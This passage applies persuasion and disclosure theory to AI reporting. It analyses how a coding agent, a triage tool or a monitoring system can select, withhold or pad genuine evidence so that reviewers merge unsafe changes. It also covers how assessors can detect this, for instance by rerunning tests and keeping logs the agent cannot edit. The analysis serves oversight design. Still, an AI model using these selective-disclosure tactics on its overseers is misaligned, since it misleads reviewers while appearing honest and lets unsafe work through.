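A deployer who can't bind the AI might try adding noise to its reports instead. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that communication can improve if a message is occasionally replaced by a random one. A reader who suspects an error treats a low report as somewhat higher, which brings her response closer to what an upward-biased sender prefers and makes finer reports possible. The gain can be small, though. At b = 0.1, replacing one message in 126 reduces the reader's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. At certain values of b, including 1/8, noise can't reduce the loss at all, and 1/8 is very near the 0.12 in the example.

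### A different disagreement, the opposite policy

The result depends on the bias being constant. Suppose instead that the system's ideal allotment rises more slowly than the right one, as it might if its training rewarded even schedules. Write the ideal as αω + c, where α is the speed at which it moves with ω and c is a constant. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse this case with a lobbyist and a politician. By the same kind of algebra, the AI's expected payoff under any policy is a constant plus

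(2α − 1) × the average of a².

The average of a is fixed, so the average of a² is larger when her allotments vary more, which happens when she learns more. The committed AI discloses everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if α is below 1/2. The constant c has no effect, so a lobbyist whose favourite policy is very different from the politician's may still be willing to fund a fully revealing study.

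Kamenica and Gentzkow's condition gives an example in which commitment harms the manager. Let α be 1/4 and c be 3/8, so that the system and the manager agree about a fault that needs half a day, but the system would give every other fault an amount of time closer to half a day than the fault needs. Without commitment, there is an equilibrium in which the system reports whether ω is below or above 1/2, and she allots 0.25 or 0.75 of a day. The system is indifferent between these allotments at ω = 1/2 and prefers the honest answer on either side. Her loss is 1/48, or 0.021. With commitment, the system chooses silence, which cuts its own loss from 0.036 to 0.005 and raises hers to 0.083.

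However, the system can get the same result without commitment by babbling. So commitment hurts the manager only if the system would otherwise have settled on the informative equilibrium. In the next example, commitment gives the AI a result it could not get otherwise.

### A triage tool that earns more from tests

The payoffs in this example are invented. A triage tool accurately detects whether a patient is ill, and the clinician who reads its report believes that 10 percent of patients are ill. She can treat, order a test or do nothing. The tool's developer is paid for tests but also has some interest in correct decisions. The tool's payoffs follow the developer's.

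| | Treat | Test | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's payoff, patient ill | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Clinician's payoff, patient healthy | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Tool's payoff, patient ill | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool's payoff, patient healthy | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the clinician thinks a patient is ill with probability p, treating is worth 2p − 1 to her, testing is worth p − 1/4, and doing nothing is worth 0. She does nothing when p is below 1/4, tests when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and treats when it is above 3/4. Without a report, p is 0.1, so she does nothing.

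Full disclosure is an equilibrium here even without commitment. If she believes the tool, it gets 0 instead of 1 when it calls an ill patient healthy or a healthy patient ill. The tool would get more from a test, but it can't credibly ask for one. If she ordered a test for every patient it flagged, it would flag everybody. A flag would then leave her estimate that the patient is ill at 10 percent, and she doesn't test at that level. The tool therefore does best by telling the truth about each patient. Her payoff is 0.10 per patient, the most she can get.

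Another equilibrium is better for the tool. In it, the tool flags every ill patient and one in 27 healthy patients. Of 300 patients, 30 are ill and 270 healthy, so it flags 40, of whom 30 are ill. A flagged patient is therefore ill with probability 3/4, at which treating and testing are equally good for the clinician, and she does each half the time. A flag is then worth 1.5 to the tool if the patient is ill. If the patient is healthy, it is worth 1, the same as no flag, so the tool loses nothing by flagging a few healthy patients and not the rest. The clinician gets 1/2 from each flagged patient, or 20 in total, which is 0.067 per patient across all 300.

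The tool can't do better than this without commitment. Since only one patient in ten is ill, some report must leave the clinician's probability of illness below 1/4, and she does nothing after it. Some healthy patients get that report, and it earns the tool 1 for each of them. No other report can earn the tool more than 1 for a healthy patient, because the tool would then send that report instead. The chance of a test after any other report is therefore at most one half, so the tool earns at most 1.5 from an ill patient.

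With commitment, the tool can be held to a policy of flagging only some of the healthy patients. It flags all 30 ill patients and 90 of the 270 healthy ones, so exactly 1/4 of flagged patients are ill. At that rate testing is only just worth it, and by the usual convention the clinician tests all 120.

| Per 300 patients | Flagged | Treated | Tested | Clinician's payoff | Tool's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
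| No report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Truthful equilibrium, no commitment | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Tool's favourite equilibrium, no commitment | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 315 |
| Policy the tool would commit to | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 420 |

The clinician gains 22.5 from testing ill patients and loses 22.5 from testing healthy ones, so she would do just as well with the tool switched off. The harm comes from the tool's ability to commit to flagging only 90 healthy patients. Without that commitment, it would gain 2 by flagging a ninety-first and only 1 by leaving him alone, so it would keep flagging them, and she would have no reason to order the tests.

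The commitment leaves the clinician worse off by 0.10 per patient if an uncommitted tool would report truthfully, by 0.067 if it would play the equilibrium that is best for it, and by nothing if its reports would be uninformative. The truthful equilibrium seems the most plausible of the three, though whether a particular tool would play it is still a guess. The tool's best equilibrium requires the clinician to treat exactly half of her flagged patients and test the other half, and she has no reason of her own to choose that split.

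### When commitment is worth something to the AI

The triage tool gains from commitment and, as Kamenica and Lin's theorem predicts, it randomises, flagging one healthy patient in three. Kamenica and Lin also prove that if the sender's favourite equilibrium without commitment requires randomising, as the one-in-27 equilibrium does, then the sender would gain from commitment.

If the reader mixes between two decisions after some report, she must be indifferent between them, but the sender almost never is at the same belief. A committed sender would have her always take the decision it prefers, or would adjust the report, so an equilibrium with mixing gives the sender less than commitment could. In the triage case, the committed tool would have her test all 40 flagged patients. If she doesn't mix, each report leads to one decision, and in each state the sender strictly prefers one of those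 decisions. It can therefore send one report per decision without randomising.

The theorem doesn't apply to the monitoring system because it requires finitely many states and decisions. The system's best committed policy is full disclosure, which involves no randomising, yet commitment cuts its loss from 0.050 to 0.0144, which would contradict the theorem if it applied. The proof relies on moving a few cases between reports without changing what the manager does. The system can't do this, because a manager who can allot any fraction of a day responds to the slightest change in what a report means.

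Kamenica and Lin illustrate the difference with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a bias above 1/2, such as 0.6. If the reader can choose any number from 0 to 1, a committed AI discloses everything. An unbound AI can't disclose everything, because in state 0 its loss would be 0.36 if it told the truth and 0.16 if it claimed 1. If the reader must choose in tenths, the committed AI can report one state-1 case in 19 as a 0. After a report of 0, the reader is then indifferent between choosing 0 and 0.1, and by convention she chooses 0.1. The AI's loss after that report drops from 0.36 to 0.35, so it now gains from randomising and the theorem holds again.

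The gain from randomising in that example is at most 0.01, and finer steps make it smaller still. The gain from commitment is large, because an AI that isn't bound to a policy would babble and lose 0.61. Kamenica and Lin show more generally that the gain from randomising can be tiny when the gain from commitment is large, and large when the gain from commitment is tiny. So in finite problems, we can tell from whether the AI would randomise whether it gains from commitment, but not how much.

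They also find that if payoffs are drawn at random and the reader has k possible decisions, commitment is worth nothing to the sender in at least 1/kᵏ of cases. That minimum is a quarter of cases with two decisions and one in 27 with three, and the actual share approaches it as the number of states grows. When there are many states, the cases where commitment is worth nothing are those where the sender can simply name the decision it wants and the reader does best to comply. Real conflicts of interest aren't random draws, so these shares are a rough indication at most.

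A reader can be badly informed even when commitment is worth nothing to the AI. In Kamenica and Lin's example, the prosecutor faces a judge who already thinks guilt 70 percent likely. He gets every conviction he wants without revealing anything, so commitment gains him nothing. The triage tool would be in the same position if 30 percent of patients were ill. The clinician would then test everyone unprompted, and the tool would get its ideal payoff of 2 each time by saying nothing. Her payoff would be 0.05, compared with 0.30 if she knew the truth. An assessor therefore needs to know the reader's payoffs as well as the AI's.

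### Working out the reader's payoffs

For a decision with a handful of states and options, an assessor can do the comparison in four steps.

1. Write down the prior and, for every state and decision, the payoff to the AI and the payoff to the reader. The AI's payoffs are the harder half, and have to come from what its training rewarded and what its deployer earns.
2. Check whether the truth sustains itself. For each state, take the decision that a fully informed reader would make, and ask whether the AI would rather have one that she would make in some other state. If it never would, full disclosure is an equilibrium without any commitment.
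3. Find the AI's favourite committed policy. With two states, the concave envelope gives it. Otherwise it is the solution to what Babichenko and colleagues call a simple linear program. One report per decision is enough, so the unknowns are the probabilities of each pairing of a state with a recommended decision. They must add up to the prior, and the reader must never do better by departing from a recommendation. The program then maximises the AI's payoff.
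4. Compute the reader's payoff under that policy, under no report and in the equilibria without commitment.

The second and third steps often settle whether commitment helps the reader. If truthful reporting does not sustain itself without commitment but the AI's favourite policy is full disclosure, as with the monitoring system, commitment gives the reader everything the AI knows. If truthful reporting sustains itself and the favourite policy hides something that matters to her, as with the triage tool, commitment can only hurt her, provided the unbound AI would have told the truth. The code review fits neither pattern, so we have to compare the reviewer's payoffs with and without commitment.

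The fourth step can be difficult because equilibria without commitment are hard to compute in general. But Babichenko and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding the sender's preferred equilibrium when there are few states, however many decisions the reader has. Triage has only two states, so it can be solved by hand.

An assessor should then repeat the comparison with slightly different payoffs, because the answer can change abruptly. Suppose the triage tool earns s from a test instead of 2, and still earns 1 from a right decision. If s is 0.99, the committed policy it prefers is full disclosure, and the clinician gets 0.10 per patient. If s is 1.01, it flags a third of the healthy, as it did at 2, and she gets 0. The monitoring system, by contrast, chooses full disclosure for any constant bias. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together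 can make the sender's best policy either more or less informative. An assessor who can establish only that an AI's aims are "mostly aligned" with the reader's does not yet know whether a commitment will help or harm the reader.

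## When the reader can verify what is reported

So far, the approval-seeking agent could claim anything and the reviewer could not check it. Letting the agent commit to a policy of its choice left her no worse off. Under verifiable disclosure, the agent can leave evidence out but cannot fake it, and letting it choose and commit to a policy lowers her score by nearly a third.

### How silence gives the agent away

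In the first example, a manager releases each change to a share of users equal to its expected quality. Quality is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and each level is equally common. The agent knows the quality, can prove it without effort, and wants the widest release it can get.

If the agent never disclosed anything, the manager would release every change to 50 percent of users. The agent would then do better by proving the quality of any change at 75 or 100. The changes left unproven would average 25, so the agent would do better by proving a 50 as well. That would lower the average to 12.5, so the agent would also prove a 25. Only worthless changes are then left unproven, and the manager, who can follow the same steps, releases them to nobody. Grossman and Milgrom described this unravelling in 1981.

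As Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, the argument in the original papers assumes that the sender gains from every increase in the receiver's response and that the receiver can respond by degrees, like a buyer choosing how much to buy. The argument also requires the manager to know that the agent has the evidence.

Unravelling still works for the code reviewer, even though she can only merge or reject. If silence ever led to a merge, the agent would stay silent about all 70 unsafe changes in every 100. At most 30 percent of the changes it didn't report on would then be safe, so she would reject them. Silence therefore leads to rejection in every equilibrium, and the agent proves that each safe change is safe to get it merged. She merges the 30 safe changes and rejects the 70 unsafe ones, even though the agent has not committed to a reporting policy.

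### What a committed agent does with its silences

Now suppose the agent can commit to a reporting policy. It still can't prove that an unsafe change is safe, but its policy determines how likely a change is to be safe when the agent stays silent about it. The agent stays silent about all 30 safe changes and roughly 30 of the unsafe ones, and it attaches proof of the flaw to each of the other 40. A change without such proof is now safe with probability 1/2, so the reviewer merges all 60 and is right 70 times in 100.

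Without the commitment, the agent would not keep to this policy, because it would never volunteer the 40 proofs. The commitment gains the agent 30 merges and lowers the reviewer's score from 1.0 to 0.7. An auditor who checked the agent's evidence would find nothing false.

### Partial commitment under the two rules

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) covers both kinds of reporting in one model. As in Fréchette's earlier design, the sender may secretly revise its announced policy once it knows the state, and ρ measures the policy's credibility. Like the coding agent, the sender always wants the same one of two decisions, whatever the state.

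Suppose first that the reviewer can't check the claims. Whenever the agent is free to revise, it reports "safe". Even if the announced policy is perfectly honest, 70 × (1 − ρ) unsafe changes in every 100 will therefore arrive labelled "safe", next to the 30 that deserve the label. She merges only if the first number is no larger than the second, which requires ρ to be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. For a reader with prior μ who needs a posterior of q, the threshold is

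(q − μ) / (q(1 − μ)).

If the claims are checkable, an agent that is free to revise proves that a safe change is safe and stays silent about an unsafe one. Silence then comes from at most 30ρ safe changes and at least 70 × (1 − ρ) unsafe ones. She merges silent changes only if the first number is at least as large as the second, so ρ must be at least 0.70. The general formula is

q(1 − μ) / (q(1 − μ) + (1 − q)μ).

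Below 0.70 the agent cannot make silence respectable, and it discloses everything. Above 0.70 it can, and it fills the silent group with as many unsafe changes as the reviewer will tolerate. The equilibrium strategies of Fréchette and colleagues give these results for the code review:

| Credibility ρ | Merged, claims not checkable | Right decisions, claims not checkable | Merged, claims checkable | Right decisions, claims checkable |
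|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 70 | 54 | 76 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Fréchette and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the state and the receiver's decision. They prove that more commitment never lowers this correlation when the receiver can't check the sender's claims, and never raises it when the receiver can. They also prove that the correlation is the same in both cases at full commitment. In their laboratory experiment, senders' behavior changed in both predicted directions.

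But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily help the reader. In the left half of the table, the correlation jumps from 0 to about 0.53 when ρ passes 0.57, because she starts merging and half of what she merges is safe. She is right 70% of the time both before and after the jump.

The threshold of 0.70 depends on an assumption about how the agent breaks ties. Above it, a safe change gets merged whether the agent proves it safe or stays silent, and Fréchette and colleagues assume that the agent proves it. If it stayed silent instead, all 30 safe changes would be in the silent group, and the agent would need a credibility of only 0.57 to get its 60 merges. An assessor who cannot tell how an agent breaks ties should use the lower threshold. For the bank reviewer, who merges only when she is 90 percent sure, both thresholds are about 0.95, so checkable claims protect her against all but the most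 reliable commitments.

### Where unravelling stops

The code review has only two states, safe and unsafe, and this matters a great deal. Suppose the agent can attach the result of a quick test that all 30 safe changes and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. The result is true, and the reviewer can check it. If the agent attaches it to those 60 changes and nothing to the rest, a passing change is safe with probability 1/2, and the reviewer merges it. The agent has no reason to prove anything more about a safe change, since it is already getting merged. The reviewer is right about 70 of the 100 changes, the same as under full commitment, even though nothing binds the agent to a reporting policy.

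Titova and Zhang prove that this holds generally: when the receiver has two options and the facts vary finely enough, a sender with verifiable evidence can get in equilibrium exactly what it could get by committing. With only two states, the sender would need to randomise, which it can't do here without a commitment. With many kinds of unsafe change, the details of the code can take the place of randomising, as the ticket numbers could earlier, so this case is closer to practice than the two-state one. There is also an equilibrium in which the reviewer treats a quick test without a full one as a sign of trouble, and the agent proves everything. Which equilibrium she gets depends on what evidence she has come to expect as normal.

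Unravelling may also not start when the reader is already inclined to approve. If 60 percent of changes are safe, she merges without any evidence, and the agent can stay silent about every change.

Another failure arises when the reader doesn't know whether the AI has evidence to show. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), whose results *Communicating with Anecdotes* summarises, found that unravelling then breaks down. Take the manager again, and suppose that for one change in five, picked at random, the agent has no evidence at all. Of 100 changes, 20 are undocumented, with an average quality of 50, and the agent knows the quality of 16 changes at each of the five levels. It now hides the 0s and the 25s among the undocumented changes. The silent group has an average quality of

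(20 × 50 + 16 × 0 + 16 × 25) / 52 ≈ 27,

so the manager releases all of them to 27 percent of users, including 16 that the agent knows to be worthless. The agent proves a 50, because 50 is better than 27, and the process stops there.

The code reviewer is affected differently. She still rejects any change the agent is silent about, because most of those are now unsafe, but 6 of them are safe, though the agent could not prove it. She judges 94 of 100 changes correctly. She lets no unsafe change through, and her mistakes hurt the people whose safe changes she rejects.

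### Evidence the agent chooses to look for

In all these cases the agent knew the state or happened to have evidence, but a coding agent usually decides which tests to run. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who starts out knowing no more than the receiver. The sender privately runs as many tests as its circumstances allow and shows whichever results it likes, but cannot fake any. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run.

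They prove that such a sender can still get its full-commitment payoff under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must be able to respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender likes no better than the responses its preferred policy produces. For an agent that only wants approval, rejection is always such a response.

Their worked example concerns a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, but the same construction fits the code review. Suppose the agent can run one test, and after each run there is an even chance that it can run another. It picks a test on random inputs that safe changes always pass and unsafe changes pass with probability 3/11 on each run. It runs the test as often as it can and shows a pass if it ever gets one. An unsafe change yields at least one pass with probability 3/7, so the reviewer sees passes for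 30 safe and 30 unsafe changes and merges all 60.

Taken at face value, a single pass would imply a 0.61 probability that the change is safe. The reviewer allows for hidden reruns and puts it at 0.5. The agent has chosen a test strict enough that she still merges the change after a pass, so her suspicion doesn't hurt the agent. Unravelling doesn't help her either, because the agent never ran a test that settled the question. It would gain nothing by running one, since safe changes already get merged and unsafe ones would lose their chance of a lucky pass.

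Arieli and Stewart also consider an agent that sometimes can't test at all. Its payoff then matches full commitment only if, in every state, its preferred policy leads to the response it likes least at least as often as it can't test. In the code review, that policy never leads to the rejection of a safe change, so any chance of having no test keeps the agent's payoff below the full-commitment level. The reviewer doesn't necessarily benefit. If the agent has no test for one change in ten, it can still get 54 of 100 changes merged, half of them unsafe, and she still makes the right decision on 70 of the 100.

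*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to a first, public test but may run others in private afterwards. Drug companies are in this position when they register one trial and conduct more after approval. Whether the sender loses its commitment payoff because the receiver is suspicious of those later tests depends on what else the sender could gain.

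Suppose a reviewer can reject a change, release it to some users or release it to everyone, and the agent values these outcomes at 0, 2 and 3. She rejects the change if she thinks the probability that it is safe is below 1/3 and releases it to everyone if that probability is above 2/3. If her prior is 0.3, the agent would like to commit to a test that leaves her either certain that the change is unsafe or believing that it is safe with probability exactly 1/3. Now suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being able to run another test in private. Whenever her belief was 1/3, the agent would use this chance to run a conclusive test and show her the result only if the change was safe, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If she sees no second result, the probability that the change is safe is therefore below 1/3, and she rejects it. No equilibrium gives the agent its commitment payoff.

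When the only options are to merge or reject, this protection disappears. The agent already gets its best outcome after "safe" and can't improve on a proven "unsafe", so it has nothing to gain from a hidden test. Dai and colleagues show that in the prosecutor's case the sender can get its commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver believes about the number of hidden tests.

Telling the reader how many tests the AI could have run can backfire. If she knows the exact number, the AI can fill out that number with tests that reveal nothing, then show her every test to prove it has hidden none. Dai and colleagues find that the AI then gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If there is no limit on the number of hidden tests she can imagine, an equilibrium exists in which she assumes the worst about anything short of full proof, and the AI reveals the state at once.

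### What a check costs

The reviewer may be able to find out the truth herself. Suppose a conclusive check takes effort worth c to her, where a right decision is worth 1. If a report leaves her with a probability p above 1/2 that merging is right, merging without checking is wrong with probability 1 − p, so she checks if 1 − p is greater than c. The agent's preferred policy under full commitment left her at 1/2, so if c were below 0.5 she would check every "safe" report, and the agent would get only its 30 honest merges.

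The committed agent can do better by making it not worth her while to check. If c is 0.2, the agent reports "safe" for the 30 safe changes and 7.5 unsafe ones, which leaves her 80 percent sure. She merges all 37.5 without checking and makes the right decision on 92.5 of every 100 changes. If c is 0.4, the agent can report "safe" for 20 unsafe changes, and she is right on 80. A lower c therefore makes the committed agent's reports more informative, even though she never checks them.

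Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, credit Matysková and Montes (2023) with a similar finding for a single receiver, but argue that a large audience reverses it. In their model, some people find checking harder than others, and people check most when the public report leaves them unsure. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that the sender makes its public reports vaguer as checking gets easier.

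Their argument is not convincing as it stands. They give the sender the highest payoff when the audience knows the truth, so a sender free to choose any policy would disclose everything, however hard checking is. They add a rule that the sender must not want to withhold evidence once it knows the state, and concede that with only checkable evidence the effect on information is ambiguous. They get their result only by letting the sender add labels that nobody can check. This model doesn't establish that fact-checkers could drive an AI into vagueness, but the idea is worth testing on a real system.

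### Room for one fact

A short report can also leave the reader badly informed, even when its evidence is verifiable. Suppose a monitoring system has hundreds of genuine log entries, each a noisy reading of how serious a fault is, but its summary has space for only one. *Communicating with Anecdotes* analyses this problem with a sender who must pick one true data point, and whose ideal decision is a fixed amount above the receiver's, as in the earlier monitoring example.

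Everyone knows how many entries the system has, so Dye's difficulty doesn't arise, but the choice of entry still causes trouble. A manager who expects an exaggerated reading subtracts the usual exaggeration. The system then gains by choosing a slightly more extreme entry than usual, and she learns to subtract more. This escalation stops only where extreme entries are scarce. In equilibrium, the system sets its target so high that the nearest entry falls short, on average, by exactly the difference between the two sides' ideals. With hundreds of entries, there is one close to any moderate target, so even a small difference in ideals pushes the choice far into the tail.

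The manager corrects for the selection by subtracting the right amount on average, but she can learn little about the typical level from extreme entries. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has fatter tails than the normal. An entry picked at random would give her an expected squared error of 2. A strongly biased system with many entries sends the largest, which gives her an error of about 1.6 however many more entries it collects. A system that knows the true level and sends the entry closest to it would give her an error of 2/n² with n entries, or 0.0002 with a hundred. An unbiased system with only two entries would give her 0.5, so she is better off with it than with the biased system. With normally distributed noise, extreme entries become more precise as the number of entries grows, and a sufficiently well-informed system is worth consulting despite its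 bias.

Commitment solves this problem. As with reports the manager can't check, the committed system's loss is her loss plus a constant, so it commits to the policy that is best for her. For common noise distributions and enough entries, that policy is to send the entry closest to the system's own best estimate.

With checkable evidence, commitment leaves the code reviewer 0.3 worse off but removes nearly all of the manager's error. The manager's case differs in that the monitoring system's objective also rewards decisions that fit the facts, and the system can't show everything it has. If the summary had room for every entry, the manager could ask for them all and read an omission as bad news, without any commitment from the system.

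### What the assessor has to check

For each claim, an assessor should first ask whether an unsafe change could produce the same evidence. A reviewer can check that all tests pass, but this separates safe changes from unsafe ones only as well as the tests do. The assessor can measure how well they do by planting known flaws and counting how many of the flawed changes still produce the evidence the agent usually attaches. If many do, the reviewer does little better than she would with no information, even though the evidence is genuine.

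The effort needed to check a report matters even when nobody checks, because it determines how many errors the agent can make without prompting a check. In the example above, the share of "safe" reports that are wrong settles at c, the effort of a check relative to the value of a right decision. So if the error rate rises when reviewers get busier, that is a sign that the agent is adjusting its reports to how willing reviewers are to check.

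The hardest thing for a reviewer to establish is what the agent could have looked at. The reviewer can establish much of this if the deployer, rather than the agent, chooses the tests, and if the test system records every run in a log the agent cannot edit. The reviewer then knows that a result exists for every change, so the agent can no longer hide results behind undocumented changes. Recording only the number of runs would not achieve this, because the agent could raise the count with tests that reveal nothing.

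Where no such record exists, she can rerun the tests that the agent reports as passed. In the example with hidden reruns, all 30 safe changes would pass again, but only about 8 of the 30 unsafe ones would. If the agent reports that 60 changes passed a test and only 38 pass on a second run, the gap suggests that the agent reported only the passing runs, although she should first account for the part of the gap that the test's known error rate explains. She should also look for changes that reviewers merged with no evidence attached. An agent without a commitment can rarely get those merged when most changes are bad, so a rising number of them suggests that the agent has found a way to make missing evidence seem acceptable to reviewers.

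## When the commitment may not hold

A deployer can announce a reporting policy and still fail to hold the AI to it. Training may not have made the AI follow the policy in every case, or an operator may be able to rewrite its instructions when an honest report would be expensive. An assessor therefore needs to estimate credibility, the probability that a report follows the announced policy. In the code review, lower credibility did not make the reviewer worse off when she couldn't check the claims. When a reader has three possible decisions, lower credibility can make her better off.

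### A central bank under pressure

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, show this with a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. She has the central bank report on it and announces in advance how the report will work. But with some probability, she can override the bank and send any message she likes once she knows the state of the economy. The firm knows this probability but can't tell whether a particular report is genuine. In the AI case, the bank corresponds to the reporting system and the leader to an operator who can sometimes interfere with it.

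| | Large investment | Small investment | No investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit, good economy | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Firm's profit, bad economy | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Leader's payoff, either economy | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The firm's profits are the same as the clinician's payoffs in the triage example. The firm invests nothing if it thinks the chance of a good economy is below 25 percent, makes a small investment if the chance is between 25 and 75 percent, and makes a large one if it is higher. Without a report, it makes the small investment and earns 1/4 on average.

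Suppose first that the leader can never override the bank. Her best policy is to have the bank's report be right three times in four. Of 24 reports, 12 concern good economies and 12 bad ones. The bank reports "good" for 9 of the good economies and 3 of the bad ones. After each of these 12 reports, the firm is 75 percent confident that the economy is good and makes a large investment. After the other 12, it is 25 percent confident and, by the usual convention, makes a small investment. Average investment is 3/2, up from 1. The firm earns 9 − 3 = 6 from its large investments and nothing from its small ones. That is 1/4 per report, the same as it earned without the bank.

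Now let credibility be 2/3, so that the leader overrides one report in three and always sends "good" when she does. If she announced the same policy as before, "good" would arrive for 10 good economies and 6 bad ones. The firm would be only 62.5 percent confident that the economy was good and would not make a large investment. If she instead announces a fully revealing report, "good" arrives for all 12 good economies and the 4 bad ones where she overrode the report, which brings the firm back to 75 percent. It makes a large investment after each of the 16 "good" reports and invests nothing after the 8 "bad" ones, so average investment is 4/3. The firm earns 12 − 4 = 8, or 1/3 per report, which is more than it earned when nobody could override the bank.

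If credibility falls below 2/3, no policy can get a large investment. Even under a fully revealing policy, more than 4 of the 12 bad economies get reported as "good", so a "good" report leaves the firm less than 75 percent confident that the economy is good. The leader does best by telling the firm nothing and collecting the small investment. Her payoff drops from 4/3 to 1, and the firm's profit drops from 1/3 to 1/4.

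The table below uses the same payoffs. Its last column gives the firm's profit if someone else had set the policy to full disclosure and the leader could only choose whether to override it.

| Credibility | Average investment, leader's policy | Firm's profit, leader's policy | Firm's profit, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
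| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

When the leader designs the report, the firm does best at a credibility of exactly 2/3, the threshold for the collapse. Between 2/3 and 3/4, its profit is 1 minus the credibility, so its profit falls as the bank becomes more independent. Above 3/4, the leader's payoff is flat too, so she has no reason to pay for a more independent bank.

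The announced policy also becomes a poor guide to what the firm learns. At a credibility of 0.8, the leader announces that the bank will call a bad economy "good" only one time in 16, compared with one in four at full credibility. Her overrides raise the actual rate to one in four. An assessor who compared the two announcements would prefer the one made at 0.8, although the firm learns the same in both cases.

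In the last column, by contrast, the policy is fixed at full disclosure, and the firm gains from every increase in credibility. So in this example, a firmer commitment harms the reader only because the party that wants to persuade her also writes the policy.

### Why less trust can mean more disclosure

An unbound sender sends only reports that earn it the highest payoff on offer. Call these the top reports, and let ρ be the credibility. In every state, top reports must then turn up at least as often as the sender is unbound:

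P(state and top report) ≥ (1 − ρ) × P(state).

For the central bank, top reports are those that lead to a large investment, and at least three quarters of them must come from good economies. Good economies make up half of all cases, so top reports from bad economies can make up at most 1/6 of all cases. The inequality requires them to make up at least (1 − ρ)/2. Both can be true only if ρ is at least 2/3, which matches the threshold formula for uncheckable claims.

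Lipnowski and colleagues use this constraint to extend the graphical method to partial credibility. The quasiconcave envelope, which gave the sender's best payoff from cheap talk, now gives its payoff from the top reports. The remaining reports can come only from the official policy. To value them, Lipnowski and colleagues cap the sender's payoff graph at the payoff from the top reports, then take the concave envelope of the capped graph. The cap is needed because the unbound sender would switch to any report that gave it a higher payoff, which would make that report a top report.

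As credibility falls, more bad cases end up in the most favourable reports, and the sender has to remove other bad cases to keep those reports persuasive. It can do this only by disclosing them in its unfavourable reports. Whether the reader gains depends on whether the unfavourable reports had combined good cases with bad ones. At full credibility, the bank's "bad" report covered 3 good economies and 9 bad ones, a mixture just good enough for the firm to make a small investment. At credibility 2/3, a "bad" report means that the economy is certainly bad, so the firm doesn't invest.

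The coding agent has no such mixture to give up. Under its preferred policy, "unsafe" is always true and "safe" always leads to a merge, so each report either reveals the state or gets the agent its best possible outcome. Lipnowski and colleagues call this pattern "show or best". They prove a result about senders that care only about the decision and whose best policy does not always fit this pattern. Outside exceptional cases, there is some prior at which the reader is strictly better off when such a sender has a lower level of credibility rather than some higher one. In the bank example, this happens at any prior between 1/4 and 3/4. With more than two states, the reader can be better off with a sender that has no credibility than with one that has full credibility.

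An assessor can apply this by reading the unfavourable reports under the policy that the AI or its developer would choose. If a code-review tool could report "minor concerns" as well as "safe" and "unsafe", and reviewers responded to that report with a partial release, the developer would put some of the seriously flawed changes in that middle category. With only two decisions there is no middle category, which is why the reviewer's score stayed at 0.7 at every level of credibility.

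These results assume that the sender and the reader settle on the equilibrium the sender likes best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a follow-up by the same three economists, gives conditions under which the sender has only one possible equilibrium payoff, and applies them to imperfect credibility. Where those conditions fail, a sender with weak commitment may be unable to steer the reader to its preferred equilibrium.

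### Sudden collapses

The leader's loss of a third of a unit at a credibility of 2/3 is an example of a general result. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that any conflict between sender and reader produces such a jump at some prior and some credibility level. There is a conflict if, in at least one state, a fully informed reader would not give the sender its favourite decision. The sender can make up for lost credibility by disclosing more, but only until its official report discloses everything.

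The coding agent's jump, at a credibility of about 0.57, is larger. The reviewer's score doesn't change, but the people who use the software go from receiving 30 safe and 30 unsafe changes to receiving nothing. A single well-publicised lapse could cause this if the system was operating near its threshold, with no warning in the earlier merge figures.

Sudden drops in the sender's payoff just below full credibility are rare. Lipnowski and colleagues show that slightly weakening a perfect commitment lowers the sender's payoff only slightly, as long as the reader doesn't have to rule out any state entirely before making the decision the sender most prefers. The exception would be a reviewer who merges only when she is certain the code is safe. If the agent is not bound by its policy one time in a million, a report of "safe" no longer makes her certain, and merges fall from 30 to 0.

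In practice the exception matters more than its rarity suggests, because strict readers come close to it. If 30 percent of changes are safe, a reviewer who needs to be 99 percent sure will act on a "safe" report she can't check only if credibility is at least 0.996. The theorem guarantees that the commitment can be slightly imperfect, but this reviewer can tolerate at most four failures in a thousand.

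### When both sides gain from a little commitment

The monitoring system gives the opposite result. It is always biased toward having the manager allot a little more time than a fault needs. If that bias is 0.3 of a day, an unbound system's reports can carry no information, so the manager allots half a day to every fault and her loss is 0.083.

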